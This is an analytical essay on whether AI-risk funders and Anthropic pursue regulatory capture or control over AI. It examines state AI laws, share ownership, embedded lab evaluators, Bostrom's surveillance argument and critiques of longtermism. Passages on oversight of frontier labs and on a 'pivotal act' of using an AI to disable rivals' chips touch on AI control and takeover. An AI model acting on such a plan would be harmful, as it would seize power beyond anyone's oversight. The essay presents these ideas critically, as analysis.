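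In the November midterm elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Center, which campaigns on AI risk, acknowledges that larger shares named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war and immigration enforcement, and that some voters object to noise and electricity bills more than to AI itself. These results are not evidence that the campaign persuaded voters, and they don't show what voters think of effective altruism.

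Effective altruists continued to discuss their political plans openly after the election. Rob Wiblin set out what he wanted from the new Congress in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organization. Because he expects Trump to veto strong AI legislation, he recommends starting with measures that both parties might support, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft, and using bills that Congress has to pass anyway. People with a secret plan to control AI would be unlikely to publish their legislative tactics. But critics who object to the movement's influence rather than its secrecy can cite the same podcast as evidence that it wants more influence.

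## Do the funders profit from the rules they support?

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve a private interest instead of the public. In its best-known form, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. Whether AI-risk funders could profit this way depends on what a rule costs, who has to pay, and who owns shares in the companies that gain.

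### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on safety tests and reports, regardless of its sales. One large developer has sales of $10 billion, so compliance costs it 0.1% of its revenue. Five startups each have sales of $20 million and a profit of $4 million. Compliance costs each of them half its revenue and turns its profit into a $6 million loss. If all five close, customers who were spending $100 million a year need another supplier. If the large developer wins half of those sales and keeps 60 cents of each dollar as profit, it earns an extra $30 million, or $20 million after paying its own compliance costs.

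The result depends on how many rivals close. If only one startup failed, the large developer would gain $10 million in sales, earn $6 million on them and end up $4 million worse off. It would also lose money if the law exempted companies with sales below $500 million, because it would still pay $10 million while the startups kept their customers. A critic who alleges this kind of capture should therefore check the exemptions first.

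A private gain is not enough to show capture, however. In their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues also require that the policy outcome be against the public interest and that industry influence on policymakers produced it. If the tests in the example prevented a disaster that would have cost far more than the lost competition, the large developer's $20 million would be a side effect of a good law.

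*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why regulatory capture is likely in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Legislators who know they don't understand AI ask experts for advice, and those experts often work for the same firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture can happen without anyone being corrupt. It argues against a central AI regulator partly because lawyers, doctors and teachers might also press the regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

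### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how moral campaigners and profiteers can end up supporting the same law. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors on Sundays. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could profit from it without ever meeting them.

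Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists model to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from startups and free software. He expected the bootleggers to win because he thought the Baptists were naive. He also suspected that people who receive salaries or grants to spread alarm are bootleggers.

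That last suspicion doesn't fit the model well, because Yandle's bootlegger profits from the law, whereas a researcher on a grant gets paid whether or not any law passes, although continued alarm may help with the next grant. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups, which gives him a financial reason to want light regulation. Wei and colleagues cite him among the people whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

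In October 2025, after the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears of AI, David Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported spared smaller companies, and that startups were among its most important customers.

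They argued again in August 2026, when Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licenses. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", meaning those with the most advanced models. The reply is useful because anyone can check it against the laws and proposals.

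### Who owns shares in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Two of the largest donors to AI-risk work were therefore early owners of a company that laws resulting from that work would regulate.

Moskovitz and Tuna's stake has been in a nonprofit vehicle since early 2025, so they can no longer spend the gains on themselves. They still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher price gives their philanthropy more money to distribute. Open Philanthropy expanded rapidly into AI policy in 2023 and 2024, before the transfer. They therefore had a real conflict of interest during those two years, though this does not show that the conflict changed any grant.

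Tallinn has expressed doubts about his investment in Anthropic. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that it was good to have a company focused on safety but that backing one also helped to spread the technology. Any shares he still owns personally would let him profit directly from a rule that favored Anthropic. But he also signed the open letter of March 2023 that asked every laboratory, including Anthropic, to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. A cynic could answer that OpenAI was ahead, so a limit at GPT-4's level would have given Anthropic six months to catch up.

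Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, involves more money. The company's seven founders have pledged 80% of their stock, about $112 billion at the issue price, so their whole holding is worth about $140 billion. If they own equal amounts, Amodei's stock is worth about $20 billion, and she would keep about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge. From 2021 until Karnofsky left the foundation in 2024, his household stood to gain from Anthropic's success, though nobody could have counted on such sums when he was directing grants.

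Funders have mostly handled such ties by disclosing them. When Open Philanthropy announced its 2017 grant to OpenAI, it stated that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother, who then worked at OpenAI. Disclosure lets outsiders discount a decision, but the person with the conflict can still take part in it. Recusal, in which that person steps aside, works well when one employee has a spouse or friend at a grantee, but badly for the Anthropic stake. If the shares raise the whole philanthropy's budget, every member of staff has some interest in them, and no disinterested colleague is left to take over the decision. Coefficient's practice of requiring a second person to approve each grant has the same limitation. Selling the shares or giving control of them to someone with no role in AI grants would remove the conflict.

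### Which companies the laws cover

The laws are a better test of the capture argument than the list of shareholders is. Legislators have usually identified the most advanced models as those trained with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and have added a second criterion based on money.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Who is spared | Positions of large AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
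| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million, and anyone who spends over $10 million adapting one | Developers below those limits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| SB 53, California (signed 2025) | Developers above 10^26 calculations with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers below the calculation limit; those above it with less revenue have lighter reporting duties | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
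| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, amended 2026) | After the amendments, much the same group as SB 53 | Smaller developers, and universities doing research | OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support, while preferring a federal law |

In the invented example, these laws would cost the five startups nothing, while the large developer would pay and gain no customers. Three of the richest AI companies also fought SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they expected it to protect them. Sacks's claim that such laws are meant to crush startups therefore looks weak, judging by which companies the laws cover.

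Anthropic could still gain against other large companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big firms may want to turn their existing practices into law, because they then avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. This fits Anthropic quite well, since it had published a safety policy and reports on its models before any state required them. SB 53 therefore required fewer changes from Anthropic than from a rival that had neither. Exempting startups does not remove that advantage over large rivals. The advantage is not necessarily against the public interest, since safety laws are normally meant to force careless companies to copy careful ones.

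A law can also affect startups that it exempts. Many startups build their products on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Investors argued that SB 1047 would make a company such as Meta reluctant to release open models, because the company might be liable for harm that others caused with them. Startups would then lose access to new free models, even though they had no compliance costs themselves.

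### Capture can also weaken the rules

Stigler's version of capture predicts too much regulation, but Wei and colleagues found that most of the specialists they interviewed feared too little. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank experts and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. They asked what AI companies wanted from policy and showed each person a list of ways an industry can influence it. Two team members then classified the answers independently.

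A majority worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to limit competition, and two of them doubted that it applied. One said that AI developers were not trying to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success. The other said that such barriers hardly matter because the billion-dollar cost of training a model already excludes most firms.

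The first reason has been out of date at least since Anthropic's stock market listing. The second still applies to companies that train the largest models, but not to those that adapt existing ones.

In fifteen of the interviews, people mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in thirteen, and influence over academics in ten. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured, and the study warns against declaring that capture has happened while the rules are still under debate.

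Seventeen interviews cannot show how common a practice is, and interviewees saw the researchers' list before saying which practices mattered. The team also excluded anyone then employed by a developer of general-purpose models. Wei was a fellow at the think tank RAND. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from late 2023, RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Readers who distrust Open Philanthropy may therefore distrust the finding that strict rules are not the main danger.

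That objection is weaker against a later study by critics of the industry. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They examined news articles published around large international AI events and found evidence of 27 patterns of corporate influence, with companies using methods similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries (University of Edinburgh, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*). News articles cover only the influence that journalists noticed, and there is probably more.

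Officials cannot avoid the problem by refusing to talk to companies. In a debate compiled by Chalfant (2026) for Semafor's *Debatable*, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project argued that AI companies should be regulated but shouldn't write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replied that governments know so little about AI that rules written without industry would fail. Both can be right if officials use companies' knowledge but also get advice from people the companies don't pay. Philanthropists say they provide such people, and a funder with Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest that matters most when it does so.

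Anthropic has sometimes asked for weaker rules. In 2024 it wanted California to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. In the autumn of 2026, a draft federal bill it had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the draft contained good provisions but would override so much state law that passing nothing might be as good. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that it would also make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that any federal law should be mostly a minimum that states could exceed, and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits. This later position would burden Anthropic more than the leaked draft would. He may have changed his mind or responded to criticism.

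### Licenses and limits on open models

The capture argument is stronger when a company needs permission to compete. Reporting rules let a newcomer enter the market and file paperwork later. Under licensing, it has to wait for approval while established firms keep selling, and the officials who decide may have learned from those firms what a safe developer looks like. Licensing could also exempt small developers, but a startup that hoped to challenge the leaders would eventually need a license.

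*DC vs. Silicon Valley* lists licensing for AI firms and restrictions on open models among the policies that effective altruists and their allies were promoting in Washington in 2023. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open models because criminals and terrorists could use them. Some researchers suspected that the movement's funders wanted to protect leading AI firms from competition. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, said instead that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer".

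In Hanson's account, sincere people accept concentration for the sake of safety, and owners of the surviving companies profit anyway. That fits Yandle's model, except that some AI-risk funders have been both Baptists and bootleggers. The financial interest is easy to see with open models, because a customer who can download a good model for little or nothing has less reason to pay Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Amodei, says Chinese open models cost up to 30 times less than American alternatives.

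Hot Air also carries the most specific accusation about a threshold, which is that Anthropic's sample legislation defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 calculations, while California and New York use 10^26 and today's leading models use about 10^27. If training costs rose in proportion to the calculations, and a model at 10^27 cost $1 billion, one at 10^25 would cost $10 million, which many startups can raise. A revenue limit like the one in SB 53 would still protect most of them, so whether the accusation holds depends on the rest of the definition. Amodei says the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". If the draft did use a 10^25 threshold without exempting small firms, it would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

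Amodei's proposal of November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), goes well beyond reporting. It outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and general control over the pace of progress. The government could block the training or release of a model whose risks it found unacceptable. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after creating a significantly stronger model before using it to develop the next one. These powers would amount to a form of licensing for the most advanced models.

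Critics disagree about how Anthropic would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the AI race while it prepared to sell shares, and argues that it should not set the pace. Commenters quoted by Hot Air claim that Anthropic wants a speed limit because it has fallen behind. A slowdown could preserve a leader's lead or let a laggard catch up, so critics could accuse a company in almost any position of self-interest. To support that accusation, they would need to show that the waiting period hurts rivals more than Anthropic. It might well hurt Anthropic more, because Anthropic says that Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI development work.

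The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published after the first essay, argues that established companies can afford heavy regulation and challengers cannot. That argument would apply to a new company trying to build a frontier model, which would already need a great deal of money. A government veto would add uncertainty that investors might not accept.

Anthropic has imposed part of the plan on itself. It says it delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a blogger who works with AI agents, objects that outsiders cannot check the original schedule. The blogger also notes that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus in October that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, which suggests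 a real disadvantage. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise does not show that investors expected to profit from the plan.

Other opponents want stronger measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would presumably hurt Anthropic's shareholders much more than a waiting period. Amodei might be offering Congress a moderate law to prevent a stricter one, which would be agenda-setting. But he also gives reasons for opposing a ban, including the fear that authoritarian states would build such systems first.

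### Who would inspect the laboratories?

The evaluators in Amodei's plan could become powerful because their findings would help decide whether a company may continue. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators about the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents and examine how it trains models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks and named METR as a possible evaluator. By November he was suggesting that evaluators could come from the government or from private organizations it licenses.

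Hot Air asserts, but does not demonstrate, that Anthropic, its investors or its friends control all the organizations able to do this work. The American Conservative makes a narrower claim, that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, which would connect it to Moskovitz and to Karnofsky's former employer. METR's own account of its funding conflicts with this, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Some of the disagreement may come from METR's history. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* explains that METR began in 2022 inside the Alignment Research Center and separated in December 2023. Open Philanthropy supported the center before the split, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to count those grants as funding for METR.

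Redwood Research would have a clearer conflict of interest if it obtained a license, because Coefficient's staff have recommended large grants to it. A foundation whose budget grows with Anthropic's share price would then be funding an organization that inspects Anthropic and its competitors. The foundation would receive no dividends from Redwood, which is a nonprofit, but it would gain a public role for people it had chosen to support. That gain fits the structural charge better than the charge of self-interest.

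A different conflict arises when AI companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and The American Conservative reports that the contract is worth $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one customer has a strong reason to keep that customer happy. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

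The proposals do not specify who should pay evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, recommends that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would support these organizations and what their business model would be. Congress could charge each laboratory a fee and let a public agency choose the evaluator. The laboratories would still pay, but they could not reward a lenient evaluator with another contract.

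Amodei also promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations that followed said that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication to protect trade secrets. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. If Faculty, the company's first embedded evaluator, counts as new, it started without the independence Amodei had described.

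OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose major redactions. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. If employees are afraid to talk to evaluators, the evaluators may learn little even with access to the company's offices.

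METR had also placed a team inside Anthropic by mid-October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He added that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz judged that the laboratories were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

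Government inspectors would avoid some of these ties, because neither Coefficient nor Anthropic would choose them or pay their salaries. They could still take jobs at the laboratories later, as officials do in other industries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI plan, argues that with only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It warns that under OpenAI's plan a company could release its model if the federal testing agency missed a deadline, so the agency would need enough staff to keep up with every release.

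## Does belief in existential risk lead people to seek control?

A funder who owns no shares in any AI company could still want power over AI, because he thinks somebody has to take control to prevent extinction. Critics who make the charge of doctrine say that belief in existential risk tends to lead there. Their argument has four steps:

1. Extinction would be so bad that preventing it matters more than almost anything else.
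2. Only a few people understand the danger.
3. Ordinary politics is too slow to deal with it.
4. Those few people should therefore steer what everyone else does.

Believers rarely put it this way, but critics claim that anyone who accepts the first three steps will find the last one hard to resist.

### A vanguard, an Antichrist and an acronym

Shyam Sankar of Palantir worries most about the few people who claim to understand AI's future. In a September 2026 essay, he calls the movement's doomsayers "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". Lenin's vanguard was a small group of revolutionaries who claimed special insight into the future and a right to make others comply. That week Sankar told Fox News that effective altruism was a "doomsday cult" that had predicted the end of humanity "since before AI was a thing", as quoted in Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism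 Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026).

The comparison fits the attitude of some believers better than their methods. Lenin's party seized power by force and banned its rivals, whereas the groups Sankar attacks have mostly asked legislatures for laws. California's governor vetoed one of the most ambitious bills, SB 1047. According to *'Attempted Coup'* (Kanchwala, 2026), Sankar also cites Bankman-Fried as a warning that the movement's language can hide self-interest. That is a different charge, because a fraudster who only pretends to fear a catastrophe lacks a revolutionary's conviction.

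Sankar is right that the fear is older than the technology, and people who form a belief before there is much evidence may not revise it when the evidence arrives. But the physicist Leo Szilard rightly worried about atomic bombs in the 1930s, years before anyone could build one. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* makes a narrower, libertarian complaint that anyone can check by reading the bills. It argues that a faction of "doomsayers" lobbies for new agencies with alarming powers.

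Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, argues that fear of catastrophe could help a ruler take over the world. In *Part II*, an October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, he begins with two religious stories from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist comes to rule the world. Thiel thinks neither story explains convincingly why people submit to the Antichrist, and that nuclear weapons supplied the missing explanation. In his account, people who fear the destruction of everything will accept a world state that promises "peace and safety", so the Antichrist would take over "by talking about Armageddon all the time". Thiel says the Antichrist would probably present himself as a great humanitarian, even "as an effective altruist".

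Thiel objects to a world state because nobody could check its power or move away from it. He says it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from programming dangerous AI. He does not deny that technology is dangerous, but he argues that people should worry more about world government because they already worry about catastrophe and hardly ever about world government. He also expects a society without economic growth to become autocratic, since its members can only fight over a fixed amount of wealth. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his views on a forum for effective altruists, adds the premise that AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future. It would follow that people should accept more risk from AI in return for growth.

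Reason (2025) reports that in lectures that leaked in 2025, Thiel named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science". He does not accuse them of bad motives. In a later essay written with Sam Wolfe, he portrays the legionnaires as naive people who help build institutions a tyrant could use, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*.

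Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir sells surveillance software and benefits from light oversight. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist could use Palantir's technology. Still, Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere, and people who think AI-risk donors are too comfortable with their own beliefs should accept that those donors may be sincere too.

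Most AI-risk groups have also asked for less than the one-world governance Thiel criticizes. The New World quotes him as calling it "the default political solution" that people have for existential risks. The laws these groups have helped promote are state laws in California and New York. Some groups, including Yudkowsky's institute, want an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI. Enforcing it would require intrusive inspections, but the countries that signed it would keep their own governments.

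Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of superhuman AI), cosmism (which looks to a future in space), rationalism (the community around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well), effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the seven have common origins and share a hope for utopia through technology. They also argue that people who expect a nearly infinite reward can excuse almost any harm on the way to it, including a race to build AI and attempts to control who builds it.

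In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, the philosopher Torres recalls being a "true believer" in longtermism who gave talks at longtermist organizations and published dozens of articles defending the view. By the end of 2019, Torres had decided that longtermism, "if taken literally", could be used to justify a wide range of extreme actions.

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of these ideas as accepting all of them. The acronym can help outsiders follow conversations between people who share a vocabulary, but an effective altruist can worry about AI without being a transhumanist. A grant for AI safety therefore doesn't show whether the donor wants a post-human future. Torres's wording also leaves open whether believers take these ideas literally enough to justify extreme acts. Many doctrines could justify such acts if people took them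 literally, but most believers never do.

Gyauch-Lewis argues that rich people took up effective altruism because it justified an oligarchy they already wanted. If so, the belief did not create their wish for power, and losing the belief would not remove it.

### What Bostrom's paper recommends

Critics often quote Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been useful or have done both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from everyday materials. In his scenario, one small group after another would have used such weapons.

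Bostrom's hypothesis, which the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* copies out, is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary on another forum, gives his threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.

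Bostrom argues that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He counts this as a real reason to want both, and one that grows stronger as the vulnerable world hypothesis becomes more probable. He also describes a device with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", which everyone would have to wear. It would record them with cameras and microphones, and AI software would scan the recordings for signs of danger.

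But he calls the hypothesis an open question and says nobody should be confident it is false. He does not conclude that governments should, all things considered, build the surveillance system, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He also does not propose that effective altruists, or any other small group, should run it.

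Critics leave some of this out when they quote him. In the Hoover interview, the host, Peter Robinson, reads out a line in which Bostrom calls effective global governance necessary for solving problems of international coordination, which sounds like a plan without the paper's conditions. Thiel then says Bostrom wants to force people "to not have too diverse a set of views". Bostrom does list changing people's motives among four conceivable responses, but he doubts that it would help much, because a few people determined to cause destruction would be enough to bring about a catastrophe.

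Thiel is still right to find the paper alarming. If a philosopher says that mass surveillance might be necessary for survival, a frightened official could use the argument and forget its conditions. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance. A world state could also create some of the danger it was meant to prevent, since it would have a reason to seek out destructive technologies to stay ahead of challengers.

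### Does the conclusion follow?

The claim that extinction outweighs almost everything else depends on a way of counting that many people reject. Loi and colleagues object that it leaves out human rights. They call its apparent fairness an "illusion of neutrality", because the calculation looks uncontroversial only since nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad. They accept that future people matter, but think longtermists have attached the wrong mathematics to that moral claim. A donor can accept the moral claim and still treat other people's rights as limits that no calculation may override.

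Even someone who accepts the mathematics need not favor control. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and a powerful world authority would cut it to 5% but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 1% to 8%. If permanent tyranny would be about as bad for the future as extinction, the combined risk rises from about 11% to about 13%, and a consistent longtermist should oppose the authority. These numbers are invented, but believers have to make an estimate of this kind, and they cannot work out the result from the size of the stakes alone.

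Longtermists have made the same point. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord counts a world locked into lasting oppression as an existential catastrophe. Loi and colleagues note that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse include AI-enabled autocracies among the "grand challenges" they expect from rapid progress in AI. Loi and colleagues think longtermists still neglect slower routes to disaster, such as human rights violations that erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat. If they are right, longtermists should, by their own standards, value democratic institutions more.

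In the September poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, which also makes it harder to claim that only a few people understand the danger. Specialists disagree about how large the risk is and which rules would help, and this weakens a believer's possible reply that the public is worried but doesn't know which rules to adopt. Someone whose estimate of the risk differs from those of equally informed people has reason to doubt it before acting on it.

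Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argue against acting alone because of what they call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each take a drastic step that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. They advise people in this position to hold back when others with the same aims and information have done so. Ord similarly warns that people who think the stakes are immense may feel licensed to do whatever it takes, and says they must resist the temptation.

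The complaint that politics is too slow is stronger. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Loi and colleagues quote, estimate that the useful mental work done by AI models is growing more than twentyfold each year. If they are roughly right, a law that takes three years to pass may regulate systems that nobody uses any more. But believers can respond by asking legislators to hurry, which leaves the decision with the legislators. Some have asked legislators for very little. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) cites an ethnographic study by researchers at UCLA and Princeton, who found that many of the AI safety community's policy recommendations amounted to letting companies regulate themselves.

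Published warnings do not guarantee good behavior. Bankman-Fried associated with people who gave such warnings and still stole from his customers. At least one idea from inside the field also fits all four steps of the charge. Researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed a "pivotal act", in which somebody would use a safe AI to prevent anyone else from building a more dangerous one. Their usual example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, although Yudkowsky said this particular act would not work.

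Participants in a 2024 discussion on the LessWrong forum disagreed about the idea. One argued that a private group attempting it would begin with acts of terrorism and might soon have to fight its own government. Another replied that describing what the owner of such an AI ought to do is different from planning to do it, and that asking a government to act leaves the government in charge. According to one participant, the institute talked around 2004 about deploying a powerful AI itself, but later gave this up.

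The pivotal act is good evidence that a person can reason from the risk of extinction to the need for extraordinary control, but today's large funders did not propose it, so it is poor evidence about them. Thiel, the institute's lead donor in its early years, is more closely connected to the idea than Moskovitz is.

### Power without a motive

In 2024 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a version of the structural charge that does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the far future. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it "tends to take actions which significantly increase its power". He did not mean that its members are selfish or that their strategies are wrong, and he accepted that nobody can get anything done without seeking some power.

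His examples are mostly ordinary activities. The community raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to shape the values that developers build into AI. It prefers to hire and fund people who already worry about AI risk. It tries to keep some research and models secret, and it recruits students, including some in high school.

Ngo thought the community sought power more than most other advocacy groups and gave three reasons. Its members judge actions by their consequences, and power helps achieve almost any goal. They feel unusual urgency and responsibility, because many of them expect the rest of the world to act too late. They also focus on elites who share their motives, partly because the field is new and its risks are abstract.

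He then argued that the world has strong defenses against groups that gain power, whatever their reasons. People often invent justifications afterwards, so outsiders cannot easily tell a good motive from a cover story and instead look at who ends up with more power. He listed examples of backlash such as criticism of billionaire philanthropy, conspiratorial journalism, complaints from AI ethics researchers about whose values AI would follow, and a movement in favor of faster progress and open models. He expected these struggles to become harsher as more people realized that control over AI was worth having, and he expected people extremely good at winning them to join in.

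Ngo recommended that the community do more to inform the public and to create safeguards against concentrated power, including its own. He also wanted it to care less about whether officials already worried about AI and more about whether they were competent, because competent people would come to see the danger as AI improved. Finally, he advised people to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" a good outcome. Someone who must guarantee success will treat other people as obstacles and try to control them, and their resistance will make him more worried and more controlling.

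Events since then mostly fit his forecast. One commenter on his post warned that the fight over open models might lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. But the September 2026 campaign against effective altruism began just after Amodei's call for a slowdown had lowered AI companies' share prices. Investors and officials who feared losing money or falling behind China would have had reason to attack the movement even if it had never recruited students. Some backlash was probably unavoidable, as it was for environmentalists, who ask polluters to bear new costs. Another reader later wrote that Ngo and others had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety out of partisan politics.

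### The replies to Ngo

Several readers complained that Ngo had not mentioned that he worked for OpenAI. The company was trying to build what it called the most powerful technology humanity had yet invented, and it stood to benefit if AI safety advocates had little influence. One reader compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners, whose advice may be useful but who should disclose his job. Ngo added a disclosure and said that OpenAI had not reviewed the post. He also wrote that AI companies seek power too, and that he had focused on the safety community because people already expect companies to do so.

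The conflict of interest is a good reason to check his examples, and most of them are accurate. Fundraising, student recruitment and work in government are all on the public record. His employment at OpenAI matters more when judging his advice, because a movement that stopped trying to place its people in powerful positions would cause the company less trouble.

Ngo's comparison with other movements is weaker. A critic asked how he knew that the community sought power more than the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, or the Fabian Society, which set out to make Britain socialist. Ngo answered that he had said "most" advocacy groups, not all, and added rapid growth to his list of reasons. He offered no measurements, though someone could compare the share of each movement's budget that goes to lobbying or the number of its former fellows in government. Without such figures, his reasons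 are plausible but don't establish the claim.

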